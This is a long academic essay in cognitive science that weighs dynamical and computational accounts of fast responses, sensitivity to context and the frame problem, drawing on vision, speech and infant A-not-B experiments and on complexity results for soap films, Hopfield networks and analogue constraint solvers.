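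Choosing seems to take time even in the fastest responses. Eight of Kirchner and Thorpe's participants also did an easier task, in which they only had to look at a single photograph that appeared on one side. Their earliest reliable eye movements began after about 90 milliseconds, on average 47.5 milliseconds sooner than when they had to find the animal. The comparison isn't perfect, because a lone picture attracts the eyes automatically and the brain may handle it by a shorter route, but the difference is still hard to reconcile with the idea that people choose in no measurable time.

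Campbell and Tanaka (2024), in *Fast saccades to faces during the feedforward sweep*, tested more directly whether one forward sweep is enough. They showed a face and a house side by side for 8, 50 or 400 milliseconds, then covered both with a scrambled mask. Such masks mainly disrupt signals returning from higher areas and leave the forward sweep largely intact. If quick eye movements towards faces depended on those returning signals, an early mask should have abolished them. The earliest reliable eye movements to faces still began within 110 to 160 milliseconds, even when people could barely see the pictures, but the median response became slower. Campbell and Tanaka conclude that the forward sweep can trigger a fast eye movement, but that in most cases the brain needs further processing first.

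Campbell and Tanaka excluded six of their 18 participants for being too slow or inaccurate even when the mask came late. The results therefore describe a small group of people who are good at the task, which is reasonable for finding out what is possible but less so for estimating typical performance.

These fast responses may also use little of the information in the picture. Campbell and Tanaka mention earlier experiments in which people's eye movements favoured faces over vehicles even after the images had been scrambled to leave only their overall mix of coarse and fine detail. A system that responds to such cues can be quick because it ignores most of the picture. People may also act before they are aware of what they have seen. VanRullen estimates that they can consciously report it about 100 milliseconds after it shows in their behaviour.

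Recognizing harder pictures appears to require feedback. In *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* (2018), Mohsenzadeh and colleagues measured the magnetic fields that brain activity produces while 17 people looked for a face in the middle of a sequence of 11 pictures, each shown for 17 or 34 milliseconds. For comparison, people also saw the target pictures alone for half a second each. They trained a computer program to tell from the brain signals which picture a person was seeing, then worked out when those signals best separated faces from other objects. The separation peaked after 136 milliseconds for pictures shown for half a second, 169 for those shown for 34 milliseconds and 197 for those shown for 17.

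If signals had only travelled forward, this information should have peaked at about the same time in all three conditions. With the rapid sequences, activity in the early visual areas also rose again, at about the time the higher area that distinguishes objects peaked. Mohsenzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the higher area was sending signals back. Their results are consistent with the eye movements at 120 milliseconds, because a peak marks when information was clearest, and people may be able to act on it sooner.

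Vanmarcke and colleagues found a similar pattern when people categorised objects such as chairs and planes. At short exposures, people were less accurate when the object was part of a scene than when it stood alone on a grey background. With longer exposures, the difference disappeared. Vanmarcke and colleagues think people need feedback to separate an object from its background, and can benefit from the scene only after that.

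Feedback fits the dynamicist view because it is a form of mutual influence among parts, but it does little to support the dynamicists' argument from speed. If Mohsenzadeh and colleagues are right, when a picture was hard to see, exchanges between visual areas made its category clear up to 61 milliseconds later than when it was easy to see. That delay is a small but measured example of van Rooij's point that settling takes time, and the fastest responses seem to need such exchanges least.

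### Preparation before the picture appears

The response times in these experiments leave out the preparation that comes before the stimulus. Kirchner and Thorpe's participants already knew that an animal would appear on the left or the right and that they had to look at it. The mark they were looking at also disappeared shortly before each pair of photographs, which is known to make eye movements start sooner.

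Hommel (2015), in *The theory of event coding (TEC) as embodied-cognition framework*, argues that the main purpose of cognition is to prepare for action. A person chooses a goal, gets the relevant actions ready and attends to whatever should trigger them. The trigger can then set off the action with little further thought, as a "prepared reflex". On this view, cognition can be slow without making action slow, so fast responses don't count against theories that explain them by internal representations. Hommel also doubts that people are often short of time, since few everyday situations demand an instant response and reflexes can deal with many of those that do.

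Some evidence shows that preparation can speed up responses. When people had to find a single photograph they had studied beforehand, their earliest reliable hand responses came after 220 milliseconds, compared with 260 milliseconds when they looked for any animal. But three weeks of daily practice with the same set of animal pictures made no difference to the earliest responses. Knowing exactly what to look for seems to help more than having seen the pictures many times.

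Preparation cannot explain everything either. In the six-picture experiment by Potter and colleagues, reading the description in advance helped people considerably at 80 milliseconds a picture but not at all at 13. People also sometimes look towards faces against instructions, which suggests that some of their readiness comes from experience or evolution rather than from the laboratory.

Hommel describes preparation as giving more weight to the internal codes that matter for the goal, while the dynamicists describe it as a balance among the available acts. Both accounts predict that a well-prepared person will respond quickly, so speed alone cannot distinguish them. Differences in speed between pictures don't distinguish them either. In Kirchner and Thorpe's experiment, average response times for 20 repeated animal pictures ranged from 215.5 to 259.5 milliseconds, and people were also more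 accurate with the faster ones. Stronger evidence would produce this pattern in a computational model, as would a stronger push in a dynamical one.

A case in which people had no chance to prepare would help, and the falling cup is close to one. A hand that starts moving 250 milliseconds after the cup slips has about 200 milliseconds left to reach it, while one that starts after 445, the median in the animal experiment, has almost none. Someone in mid-conversation who has not been told to expect anything is unlikely to match a practised participant's fastest responses. This fits ordinary experience, in which people sometimes catch the cup and often don't.

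### Speech and local reflexes

Speech gives the dynamicists some of their best examples, because people can repeat what they hear very quickly. Carol Fowler and colleagues tested this in 2003. A recorded speaker held an "ah" sound for an unpredictable time and then switched to "pa", "ta" or "ka". In the simple version of the task, each participant always answered with the same syllable, whatever the speaker said. In the choice version, they repeated the speaker's syllable. Having to choose added only 26 milliseconds to the response time, whereas in most laboratory tasks it adds 100 to 150.

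Fowler and colleagues explain this by a close link between hearing speech and producing it. They argue that listeners perceive the speaker's movements, so people who hear "pa" already know what to do with their own lips. In a further experiment, choices took much longer when people could not use this link. A computational theorist can reply that years of talking have taught people to go directly from each speech sound to the matching movement. In either case the choice is fast because it requires little translation, though it still adds 26 milliseconds.

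Some people can repeat continuous prose about a quarter of a second behind the speaker. William Marslen-Wilson found in 1973 that even their mistakes tended to fit the grammar and meaning of what they had just heard, so context was evidently affecting their speech within that quarter of a second. But the earlier words had been available for longer than that, and they made the next ones easier to anticipate.

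Scott Kelso, Betty Tuller, Eric Vatikiotis-Bateson and Fowler found even faster adjustments in 1984, in the jaw experiment that Kloos and Van Orden cite. A speaker said either "bab" or "baz", and on some trials, as the jaw rose for the final consonant, a small motor pulled it down with about the force of a 600-gram weight. The lips have to close for the final "b" in "bab", and when the motor pulled during that word, the lip muscles began to compensate within about 20 to 30 milliseconds. During "baz", which ends with the tongue close to the roof of the mouth, the tongue muscles became more active and the lips did not actively compensate. These responses occurred the first time the motor pulled, so speakers had not learned them through practice in the experiment.

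Twenty or 30 milliseconds is too short for a deliberate decision but long enough for a reflex. A nerve signal travelling at 50 metres per second takes 6 milliseconds to cover 15 centimetres from the jaw to the brainstem and the same distance back to the lips. This leaves at least 14 milliseconds for the sense organs, the connections between neurons and the muscle. A fixed reflex could not explain the responses, because it would produce the same one in both words. But the nervous system could adjust the reflex in advance for the word the person is about to say, strengthening the route to the lips for "bab" and the route to the tongue for "baz".

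When something suddenly stretches an arm muscle, a first response comes through the spinal cord within about 50 milliseconds and depends little on what the person intends. A second response, between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after the stretch, involves the motor cortex and changes with the instructions the person has received. People also tighten their grip automatically about 70 milliseconds after an object starts to slip through their fingers, which may often keep them from dropping it.

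A collection of reflexes set for a particular word is still a synergy, but the jaw experiment doesn't show how the reflexes were set. They may have organised themselves as the person began to speak, or the brain's plan for the word may have adjusted each one beforehand. Either would allow a response after 20 or 30 milliseconds, because the reflexes would already be set.

### A difficulty for enactive theories

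Ultrafast responses are also a problem for some theorists who share the dynamicists' distrust of computation. According to the enactive approach, cognition is sense-making, which means that an organism deals with its surroundings in terms of what matters for its survival. To do so, it must monitor how it is faring and regulate its behaviour accordingly. Laura Mojica and Tom Froese point out that people sometimes respond appropriately in less time than the body needs to monitor and regulate a movement centrally, for example through long-range signals between brain and muscles. If sense-making requires such regulation during the act, these responses would not count as sense-making.

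Mojica and Froese trace the difficulty to what enactive theorists call structural determinism, the assumption that an organism's behaviour is based only on its present structure and circumstances. They propose rejecting this assumption. In their view, regulation belongs to the interaction between organism and surroundings over a period that includes the past. The lips' response to the pull on the jaw can then be an act of sense-making because of the speaker's history of talking, even though no central process monitors it as it happens.

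This is a sensible account of why a fast response counts as right or wrong for the person who makes it, but it doesn't explain how the response comes about so quickly. Suppose two speakers had different histories but the same nerves, muscles and posture when the motor pulled. Their lips would presumably move in the same way over the next 30 milliseconds. The past can affect that movement only through the traces it has left in the body and the surroundings, such as practised connections, a prepared reflex or the position of the jaw. An explanation of the speed has to describe those traces, whether in computational or dynamical terms.

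## What sensitivity to context shows

Traces of the past in people's nerves, muscles and surroundings also affect what they do. Dynamicists rely on this sensitivity to context as heavily as on speed. It raises the separate problems of why small changes in circumstances alter behaviour and how people find what is relevant to their situation among everything they know.

A system can respond to small cues without being able to find which cues are relevant. A smoke alarm responds to a little smoke, but it responds the same way to burnt toast and a house fire. The two-percept network also responds to a tiny cue, but its designer chose which cue. Finding what is relevant also means ignoring most changes, so a person who reacted to every detail would be worse at catching cups.

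### The frame problem

Suppose the person misses the cup, and tea runs across the table towards a contract and a laptop. They grab the contract first, because the friend mentioned last week that it was the only copy. They don't stop to check whether the spill has changed the number of chairs in the room. The frame problem is to explain how people think of relevant facts, such as the contract being the only copy, without also having to consider irrelevant ones, such as the number of chairs.

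The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a narrower version of this problem in 1969. They were trying to describe actions in formal logic and found they had to state everything an action leaves unchanged as well as everything it changes. Philosophers later widened the problem to cover relevance in general.

Checking a million beliefs at 1,000 per second would take about 17 minutes. Checking them all at once would remove this delay, but beliefs often matter only in combination. For example, the contract is at risk because it is on paper, the ink runs when wet, and the tea is heading towards it. A million beliefs form about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ groups of three. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons could check 1,000 groups per second, the whole brain would still need about half an hour to check them all.

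The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that the mind avoids this problem in perception but not in deciding what to believe. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that perception is fast because it is done by modules, which ignore most of what a person knows. For example, two lines can still look unequal to someone who has measured them and found them the same length. Deciding what to believe is different because almost anything a person knows might be relevant.

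Fodor developed the point into an argument against computational theories of thinking in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). A computation, as he understood it, responds to the form of the representation it operates on. But how much a belief matters depends on the person's other beliefs, as the letter matters more because of the contract. A computational system would therefore have to check all its beliefs, which takes too long, or use a rule of thumb to select a few. Something would then have to choose the right rule of thumb for the situation, which raises the same problem. Fodor still thought computation explained modules, but he concluded that nobody had explained the rest of the mind, and he did not adopt dynamics as an alternative.

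The argument's weak point is the regress at the end, because a learned association can bring a rule of thumb to mind without comparing it with others, just as a spill brings a cloth to mind. A system that works this way will sometimes overlook things, but so do people, who may save the letter and forget the bag on the floor. Fodor's favourite example of thinking in which anything may be relevant was science, where finding the relevant fact can take many people many years. The argument depends on the assumption that people are both quick and reliable at finding what is relevant, but much of the time they are only one or the other.

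In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, argued that computer scientists began with facts stripped of context and then needed rules to determine which facts mattered. Those rules would need further rules to determine when they applied, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought skilled people never start from neutral facts. Someone who has spent years around tables and tea immediately sees the letter as something to rescue.

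This is a good description of what it is like to cope with a spill. But we can't infer from it what kind of process produces the experience, because something can seem immediate when the brain has done a great deal of work that the person didn't notice. Dreyfus later looked for that process in the work of Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist who recorded brain activity in rabbits as they smelled things. Hollis and colleagues describe one of Freeman's findings. A rabbit that has learned to respond to banana oil shows a particular pattern of activity when it sniffs the oil. If it then learns something unrelated about the smell of sawdust, its pattern for banana oil changes too.

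The rabbit's brain evidently responds to a smell in a way that already reflects what the animal has learned, rather than keeping a fixed code for each smell and looking up its meaning afterwards. This supports Dreyfus, but connectionist networks have the same property, because they store many memories in the same weights and new learning can alter old responses.

### The A-not-B error

The experiments that dynamicists cite most often are about small changes in context. In one of the best known, which goes back to the psychologist Jean Piaget, an infant of about eight to twelve months sits in front of two hiding places, A and B. An experimenter hides a toy at A several times, and each time the infant reaches for it. The experimenter then hides the toy at B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A.

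Piaget believed that infants of this age think of an object as something to be found where they found it before. This is hard to accept as the whole explanation, because in later experiments, infants made the same error when the covers were transparent, and even when the experimenter hid nothing and only drew attention to one of two lids.

In 1999 Linda Smith, Esther Thelen and colleagues found that 10-month-olds who sat for the A trials usually reached correctly if someone stood them up before the B trial. They explained that reaching while standing takes different muscle forces, so the memory of the earlier reaches no longer interferes. If the error came from lacking a concept of objects, standing up should not have prevented it.

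When an infant stands up at a fixed table, however, the hiding places also change position relative to the hand, and this turned out to be the reason for the improvement, rather than the muscles. *Postural change effects on infants' AB task performance* (Lew, Hopkins and colleagues, 2007) separated the two changes by raising the table along with the infant in one condition. These infants did poorly even though they were standing. Only those whose hands were in a new position relative to the hiding places succeeded. Lew and colleagues conclude that the interference affects the planning of the reach rather than its execution. Infants' memory of the earlier reaches therefore seems to record where the target was relative to the hand, which makes it sensitive only to certain changes of context.

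### A field of possible reaches

Thelen, Gregor Schöner, Christian Scheier and Smith published a mathematical model of the error in 2001. It represents the infant's readiness to reach in every possible direction as a field of activation, u(x, t), where x is the direction and t the time. Leaving out random noise, the field changes according to

$$\tau\frac{\partial u(x,t)}{\partial t} = -u(x,t) + h + S(x,t) + \int w(x-x')\,f(u(x',t))\,dx'$$

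The constant τ sets the pace of change, and h is the resting level to which activation returns when nothing else affects it. The input S combines the sight of the two hiding places, the experimenter's cue and the memory of previous reaches. The integral adds up the influence of all the other directions. The function w specifies that nearby directions excite one another and distant ones inhibit one another, and f ensures that only sufficiently active directions have any influence.

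A version with just two directions shows how the error arises. Suppose that the memory of earlier reaches keeps A at 1 above its resting level, while B is 3 above it at the moment the toy disappears. Let τ be 2 seconds, and let a direction add 2 to its own input for as long as its activation is above zero. (These values are for illustration, and the two directions do not inhibit each other.) A rests at h + 1, while B changes according to

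$$2\frac{du_B}{dt} = -u_B + h + \begin{cases}2 & \text{if } u_B > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With h at −3, B starts at zero and gets no support from itself. It fades, and A overtakes it after 2.2 seconds. An infant who reaches before then goes to B, and one who reaches later goes to A. Thelen and colleagues modelled development by raising the resting level, which has the following effect:

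| Resting level h | Delay after which A overtakes B |
|---|---|
| −3 | 2.2 seconds |
| −2.5 | 3.2 seconds |
| −2.1 | 6.1 seconds |
| −1.5 | never |

Once h is above −2, B's support for itself keeps it active after the cue has gone. Infants develop in much this way. Adele Diamond found in 1985 that the delay needed to produce the error grew by about two seconds with each month of age. A gradual change in one parameter can therefore switch the field suddenly from losing the cue to retaining it.

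The model also accommodates the effect of standing up. If the infant's memory of the earlier reaches no longer lines up with the present position of A, it gives A no advantage, and B stays ahead however low the resting level is. The model also correctly predicts that infants who happen to reach for B during the A trials tend to do so again, because every reach leaves a memory.

Schöner, in *Dynamical Systems Thinking*, contrasts field models with looser talk of self-organisation, in which a ball rolls into a valley in a landscape. He calls this image fuzzy because it doesn't explain how the surroundings shape the valleys or how a child chooses among them. It also has no place for inner states, such as an intention that the infant holds in mind during the delay. In the field model, the sustained activity at B is such a state. Schöner also thinks that a theory of behaviour needs representations,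 so few computational theorists would have reason to reject this dynamical explanation.

### Two kinds of memory

Yuko Munakata explained the same error with a connectionist network in *Infant perseveration and implications for object permanence theories* (1998). Her model has two kinds of memory. Each reach for A strengthens the connections that led to it, leaving a latent trace that makes the next reach for A more likely. An active trace stores the latest hiding place, but lasts only while the network's units keep firing. When the active trace for B fades, the latent trace for A directs the reach back to A.

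*Development of PFC Active Memory Strength and the A-not-B Task*, by O'Reilly, Munakata and colleagues, presents a textbook version of the model that represents age by the strength of the excitatory connections among units in the prefrontal cortex. Stronger connections let "older" networks hold information longer.

The two models are very similar. Munakata's latent trace plays the same role as the memory input in the field model, and her active trace corresponds to the self-sustaining activity at B. The field model makes it easier to see when a memory becomes stable, while Munakata's model explains more fully how experience creates the bias towards A by changing the network's connections. Her network also has separate outputs for looking and reaching, which helps explain why infants sometimes look at B while they reach for A.

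The field model's supporters presented it as showing that cognition is embodied. Munakata, Sahni and Yerys (2001), in *An embodied theory in search of a body*, questioned how well it showed this. The model's equation has no terms for the arm, its muscles or gravity, so the body can affect the field only through its input, much as it might affect an ordinary computational model.

The A-not-B error is strong evidence against the idea that infants either have or lack a concept of objects that works the same way in every task. It does not by itself rule out stable components, because in both models the rules governing the parts stay fixed during a trial while the reach changes with delay, history and position. The argument of Hollis and colleagues against stable components works here only if the components are insensitive to context. The error is also an odd example of finding what is relevant,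 because the infant's history affects the reach when it should no longer matter.

### "Say" and "stay"

History also affects adults, even when they only have to report which word they heard. In the "say" and "stay" experiments, listeners hear "say" when the silent gap after the "s" lasts 0 to 20 milliseconds and "stay" when it lasts 60 to 80. At around 30 to 50 milliseconds, a small change in the gap can change which word they hear.

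Betty Tuller, Pam Case, Mingzhou Ding and Scott Kelso reported how this switching point moves in *The Nonlinear Dynamics of Speech Categorization* (1994). They lengthened the gap from 0 to 76 milliseconds in steps of 4 and then shortened it again, or did the reverse. After each sound, listeners pressed a key to show which word they had heard. Most researchers had played such sounds in random order, which hides any effect of the previous sound.

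Sometimes listeners showed hysteresis, the result that dynamicists usually emphasise, and kept hearing the first word for longer. But Tuller reports in *Categorization and Learning in Speech Perception as Dynamical Processes* that contrast, in which listeners switch early to the other word, was equally common. A fixed switching point was much rarer than either.

Tuller and colleagues modelled the percept as a single number, x, which is positive for "say" and negative for "stay":

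$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k + x - x^3$$

The parameter k biases the system towards one word or the other and rises with the length of the gap. An attractor disappears when it merges with the unstable point beside it, which happens where the slope of the right-hand side is zero, so 1 − 3x² = 0 and x is about ±0.58. Substituting these values into the equation gives k = ±0.385. Only "say" is stable when k is below −0.385, and only "stay" is stable when k is above 0.385. Both are stable between these values.

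This equation produces hysteresis but never contrast. To get both, Tuller and colleagues let k depend on how long the listener has been at the task. If λ is the gap on a suitable scale, then

$$k = k_0 + \lambda + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \varepsilon\,\theta\,(\lambda - \lambda_f)$$

Here λ_f is the gap at the far end of the run, and θ is 0 during the first half and 1 during the second, when the listener has heard enough repetitions. The number ε stands for factors such as attention, learning and experience with the language. As an illustration, let k₀ be −1 and let λ go from 0 to 2 as the gap grows from 0 to 76 milliseconds. Without noise, the word then changes at these gaps:

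| ε | "Say" becomes "stay" | "Stay" becomes "say" | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 ms | 23 ms | hysteresis |
| 0.77 | 38 ms | 38 ms | fixed switching point |
| 1.5 | 24 ms | 44 ms | contrast |

The model can produce all three possible patterns by changing one number, so the fact that all three occur gives it little support, and it needed a further test. With ε at 1, k is −0.5 for the gapless sound at the start of the run and −2.5 for the same sound at the end, so "say" should be more stable the second time. Earlier research suggested the reverse, because people who hear one speech sound repeatedly become less ready to hear it. In a second study, Tuller and colleagues asked listeners to rate how good an example of the word each sound was. Listeners rated the same sound higher at the end of the sequence than at the beginning, as the model predicted.

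This is a success for the dynamical approach, and nobody would have noticed the pattern if the sounds had stayed in random order. But speech perception may still have stable components. The two-percept network also shows hysteresis, though its parts never change, and a detector that becomes less responsive with use can produce contrast. The experiments do rule out a detector with a fixed threshold that responds to each sound as if it were the first.

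The model also has a gap, since it uses ε to represent attention and learning but doesn't explain them. The frame problem doesn't arise in the model because the listener always chooses between the same two words and so has nothing to search through.

### Context and interference in sentences

Listeners following a sentence face something closer to the frame problem, because each new word could relate in many ways to what they have already heard. They often work out the relevant connection very early. In an experiment by Gerry Altmann and Yuki Kamide, people looked at a picture containing a ball, a cake, a car and a train while they listened to a sentence that began "The boy will eat the". They started looking at the cake before they heard the word "cake".

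Other experiments suggest that context takes a moment to work. Michael Tanenhaus and colleagues played people sentences such as "They all rose" and then showed them a word to respond to. When "flower" appeared immediately after "rose", people responded to it faster, even though "rose" could not mean the flower in that sentence. When "flower" appeared 200 milliseconds later, "They all rose" sped up responses less than "She held the rose" did. Psychologists once took such findings as evidence for modules like Fodor's, in which a word activates all its meanings before context can select one.

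Kukona, Cho and colleagues, in *Lexical Interference Effects in Sentence Processing*, tried to explain both sets of results in one framework with two self-organising networks. Units in such a network become active to the extent that they fit some part of the input, and the patterns they form create expectations about the next word. The network should therefore anticipate likely words but also respond, more weakly, to things that fit only one word of the sentence.

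Kukona and colleagues tested this prediction by having people listen to "The boy will eat the white" while looking at a display that included a white cake, a white car and unrelated objects. People looked most at the white cake, but they also looked at the white car more than at the unrelated objects, even though they had already heard "eat" and a car is inedible. The effect was even stronger in an earlier experiment, in which people heard "Toby arrests the" and knew that Toby was always the one who acted. During the verb, they still looked at a policeman almost as often as at a crook.

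The pattern fits a simple sum in which "eat" adds one point to anything edible and "white" adds one to anything white. The cake gets two points, the car one and the unrelated objects none. A listener who used "eat" to rule out everything inedible would give the car no points. But people sometimes say unexpected things. A child playing with a dog's bone may say that the bone is climbing the dog house, and a listener who had ruled this out would not understand.

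These results count against the strongest claims on both sides. People looked at the cake in advance, so they were not processing each word in isolation. But they were also drawn to the car, which should not have happened if the whole context shaped every response from the start. Evidently some processes respond to a word in much the same way whatever came before it, at least briefly, roughly as a stable component would.

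The networks that predicted them are self-organising, but they are also computational models, like other connectionist networks. They account for sensitivity to context and its limits, but only for sentences and objects that their designers chose.

### Whether finding what is relevant is computational

Some theorists argue that no model of this kind could solve the frame problem. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that every living thing, down to bacteria, does something that algorithms cannot. Their argument rests on a distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as a game of chess, someone has already specified the possible moves and what counts as winning. Organisms live in a large world, where cues are scarce and ambiguous and few problems are already defined. Before an organism can solve a problem by following rules,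 it has to turn a vague situation into a definite problem.

Jaeger and colleagues call this step relevance realisation. They argue that an algorithm cannot take it, because an algorithm works only with the symbols and operations its formal system provides. In their view, organisms can take it because they build and maintain themselves and so have something at stake. Organisms constantly play competing strategies off against each other. This changes their goals, their abilities and the opportunities around them, which all affect one another. Jaeger and colleagues compare this with natural selection, in which fitness also depends entirely on the circumstances. They conclude that cognition is not computational at its core.

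Jaeger and colleagues are right that stating a problem is often harder than solving it, and that modellers tend to state it themselves. Their argument is weaker elsewhere. A learning program follows a fixed rule, but the categories it acquires depend on what it encounters, and its programmer may never have thought of them. Jaeger and colleagues would say these categories were already implicit in the program's rules. But in that sense, everything a person can think of may be implicit in the laws that govern brains, bodies and their surroundings. They need a reason to count this against programs and not against people.

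Computation can also handle mutual dependence. Suppose x must equal 1 + y/2 and y must equal x/2. A program can start with both at zero and keep updating them in turn. After one round they are 1 and 0.5, after two they are 1.25 and 0.625, and they approach 4/3 and 2/3. Jaeger and colleagues mean a much richer kind of dependence, in which the organism creates new possibilities that nobody could have listed in advance. But they would have to show that this novelty makes the process impossible to compute. The comparison with natural selection doesn't help them, since programmers have long used simulated selection to find designs they had not foreseen.

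Making strategies compete and checking which one is working also takes time, because any process that does it needs several rounds. Even if Jaeger and colleagues are right that relevance realisation is not computational, they still have to explain how the person at the table thinks of the contract before the tea reaches the letter.

Fodor and Dreyfus made claims about computers as well as people, and computers have changed a great deal since they wrote. In 2009 Hollis and colleagues could still point out that long multiplication is easy for computers and hard for people, while finding one's way around is the opposite. By late 2026, language models running on digital computers routinely work out which meaning of a word someone intends, take a hint from earlier in a conversation, and find the few relevant files in a large program after a vague request. They do this without a living body or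 a list of what matters in each situation. So the ability to pick out what is relevant in open-ended tasks does not depend on being alive, and Dreyfus's objection is stronger against the hand-written rules of 1972 than against computation in general. The models' success is much weaker evidence about how people do it. The models learned from vast amounts of text in which people had already selected what was worth mentioning, and a person learns the same skill from far fewer words. Two systems can also reach the same answer by different procedures, so the models' success is evidence that a computational explanation of how people judge relevance is possible, but it does not settle whether that explanation is true.

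## Whether continuous dynamics, bodies or surroundings can escape intractability

Finding what is relevant and coordinating a reach both require satisfying many constraints at once, so van Rooij's argument applies to both. Dynamicists can answer that physical systems settle without computing anything, that limits on step-by-step procedures do not apply to systems that change continuously, or that people need only a good enough configuration. They could also say that the body, the surroundings and evolution have already solved most of the problem.

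### Soap films and proteins

The shortest road network linking several towns often has junctions outside the towns. Finding this network, which mathematicians call a Steiner tree, is NP-hard. When someone dips two glass plates joined by pegs into soapy water and lifts them out, a soap film connects the pegs in a short network. Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor argued in *P=NP* that the film forms the shortest network in a handful of steps and that a computer can simulate the film efficiently. They concluded that P equals NP.

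Aaronson tried this with glass plates, copper rods and between three and seven pegs, and described the results in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005). With three or four pegs the film usually formed the shortest network, but not always, and it was less reliable with more pegs. Dipping the same pegs twice could produce different networks, and some films left a peg unconnected. Other films started in a poor configuration and improved slowly, which could take about ten seconds even with four or five pegs.

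A soap film shortens itself through small changes and stops when no small change would make it shorter. Aaronson compares it to a rock stuck in a mountain crevice, which would have to roll uphill before it could reach the valley. His experiment was informal and used too few pegs to show how settling time grows with the number of pegs, but it does refute the idea that films always find the shortest network.

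Proteins are a better example for the dynamicist. A protein is a long chain of amino acids that folds into a compact shape. A standard simplified model places the chain on a grid and lowers its energy when certain units touch. Finding the lowest-energy fold in this model is NP-hard, yet natural proteins fold reliably, often in well under a second.

Aaronson argues that proteins probably evolved not to have misleading local optima, because an organism that relied on a protein with an unpredictable shape would be at a disadvantage. This protection can fail, as it does with prions, the misfolded proteins behind some brain diseases. If engineers built a protein to represent a hard logical problem, there would be no particular reason for it to fold as quickly. Natural proteins are therefore a restricted family of cases, like the tree-shaped bodies in the 50-part example. Physical settling can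 be fast and reliable, but in natural proteins this is due to evolutionary selection, since other chains obey the same physics.

### How long networks take to settle

Hopfield proved that the energy of his networks falls with every update, so they must eventually stop, but not necessarily soon or in the best state. Suppose three units can each be only on or off, and each should differ from the other two. At least two of them must match. In a large network with many such conflicts, finding the state with the fewest matching pairs is NP-hard.

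A dynamicist may be content with any stable state. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) explains that finding one is among the hardest problems in PLS, a class of problems that one can attack by repeated small improvements. The task is probably not NP-hard, but no known method for it is always fast. Updating one unit at a time, as Hopfield's networks do, can take exponentially many steps.

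Settling can be slow even when the constraints are easy. Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy (2026), in *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP*, studied variables linked in a simple chain, each with five possible values. Every link gives a score to each combination of neighbouring values, and the system changes one variable at a time whenever this raises the total score. Heimann and colleagues constructed chains of 2n + 1 variables that take exactly

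$$2^{n+3} - 7$$

steps to settle from a particular starting state. Only one change improves the score at each step, so a different order of updating would not help. A chain of 49 variables needs 134,217,721 steps, which would take about 15 days at 10 milliseconds a step. A procedure that works along the chain from one end, comparing 25 pairs of values at each of the 48 links, can find the best state of all after 1,200 comparisons.

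So a process with no controller can be impractically slow at a task that another procedure completes quickly. But these chains are very unlike anything in a body. In the chain of 49 variables, the largest scores are around 10⁵¹, while each step improves the total by exactly 1. No nerve or muscle could combine such strong influences with such fine distinctions, and even slight noise would swamp those distinctions. Heimann and colleagues also prove that a chain of two-valued variables always settles in a number of steps that grows no faster than the square of the chain's length.

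Noise in the strengths of the connections can make settling much faster. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP*, studied networks of two-valued variables whose weights contain some randomness. The total score can rise only so far, so a very long run must consist almost entirely of tiny improvements. If the weights are slightly random, a long series of improvements is very unlikely to contain only tiny ones. With high probability, the number of steps is therefore at most

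$$\phi\, n^{O(\sqrt{\log n})}$$

for n variables, where φ is larger when there is less randomness. This grows slightly faster than a polynomial but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. *Local max-cut in smoothed polynomial time* (2016) proves a fully polynomial limit for networks in which every pair of units has a noisy connection.

Because the strengths of biological connections are never exact, these results support the dynamicists' confidence that real networks settle quickly. But the results concern the time needed to reach some stable state, possibly a bad one, while van Rooij's argument was about reliably reaching the right one.

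Building the network in hardware does not remove this difficulty. *Hopfield Networks in Non-volatile Memory* (2026) describes how such networks can tackle problems like colouring a map or planning a salesman's route. Each update can be very fast, but the network still moves towards a local minimum of its energy. If all the units update at once to save time, the network may cycle endlessly among the same states.

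### An analogue solver and transient chaos

Síma and Orponen proved in *Exponential Transients in Continuous-Time Symmetric Hopfield Nets* that continuous networks can also take exponentially long to settle. This matters because a dynamicist can object that the results above count separate steps, while brains and bodies change continuously. The proof uses a network that behaves like a binary counter and must run through its long count before it settles. In a later paper, *Continuous-Time Symmetric Hopfield Nets Are Computationally Universal* (2003), they showed that families of such networks can carry out any computation that needs only a polynomial amount of memory, so settling can be a way of computing rather than an alternative to it.

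*Optimization hardness as transient chaos in an analog approach to constraint satisfaction* (Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai, 2011) describes a system that uses continuous change to solve logical constraints called clauses, such as "the left hand moves, or the right hand moves, or the trunk turns". A clause holds if at least one of its parts is true. Parts can be negative, such as "the trunk does not turn", so satisfying one clause can make another harder to satisfy. Choosing which statements are true and which are false so that every clause holds is NP-hard when clauses have three or more parts.

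In the solver, each statement i has a value s_i that moves continuously between −1 for false and 1 for true. For a clause m with k parts, the degree of violation is

$$K_m = 2^{-k}\prod_i (1 - c_{mi}s_i)$$

Here c_mi is 1 if statement i appears in the clause, −1 if its negation does and 0 if neither does. K_m is 1 when every part of the clause is false and 0 when any part is true. If all three statements in the example are at 0, halfway between true and false, K_m is 1/8.

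The simplest approach would be to let the values slide downhill on an energy that adds up the squares of all these violations. Like the soap film, the system would often get stuck. Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai therefore gave each clause a changing weight a_m and used the equations

$$V = \sum_m a_m K_m^2, \qquad \frac{ds_i}{dt} = -\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_i}, \qquad \frac{da_m}{dt} = a_m K_m$$

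The values still move downhill, but the landscape changes as the clause weights grow. The longer a clause stays violated, the larger its weight becomes and the harder the clause pushes the values to satisfy it. If K_m stayed at 0.5, the weight would grow nearly 150-fold in 10 units of time and about 5 × 10²¹-fold in 100. This growth eventually moves the system out of a trap. Mathematical arguments and simulations indicate that the system finds a solution whenever one exists.

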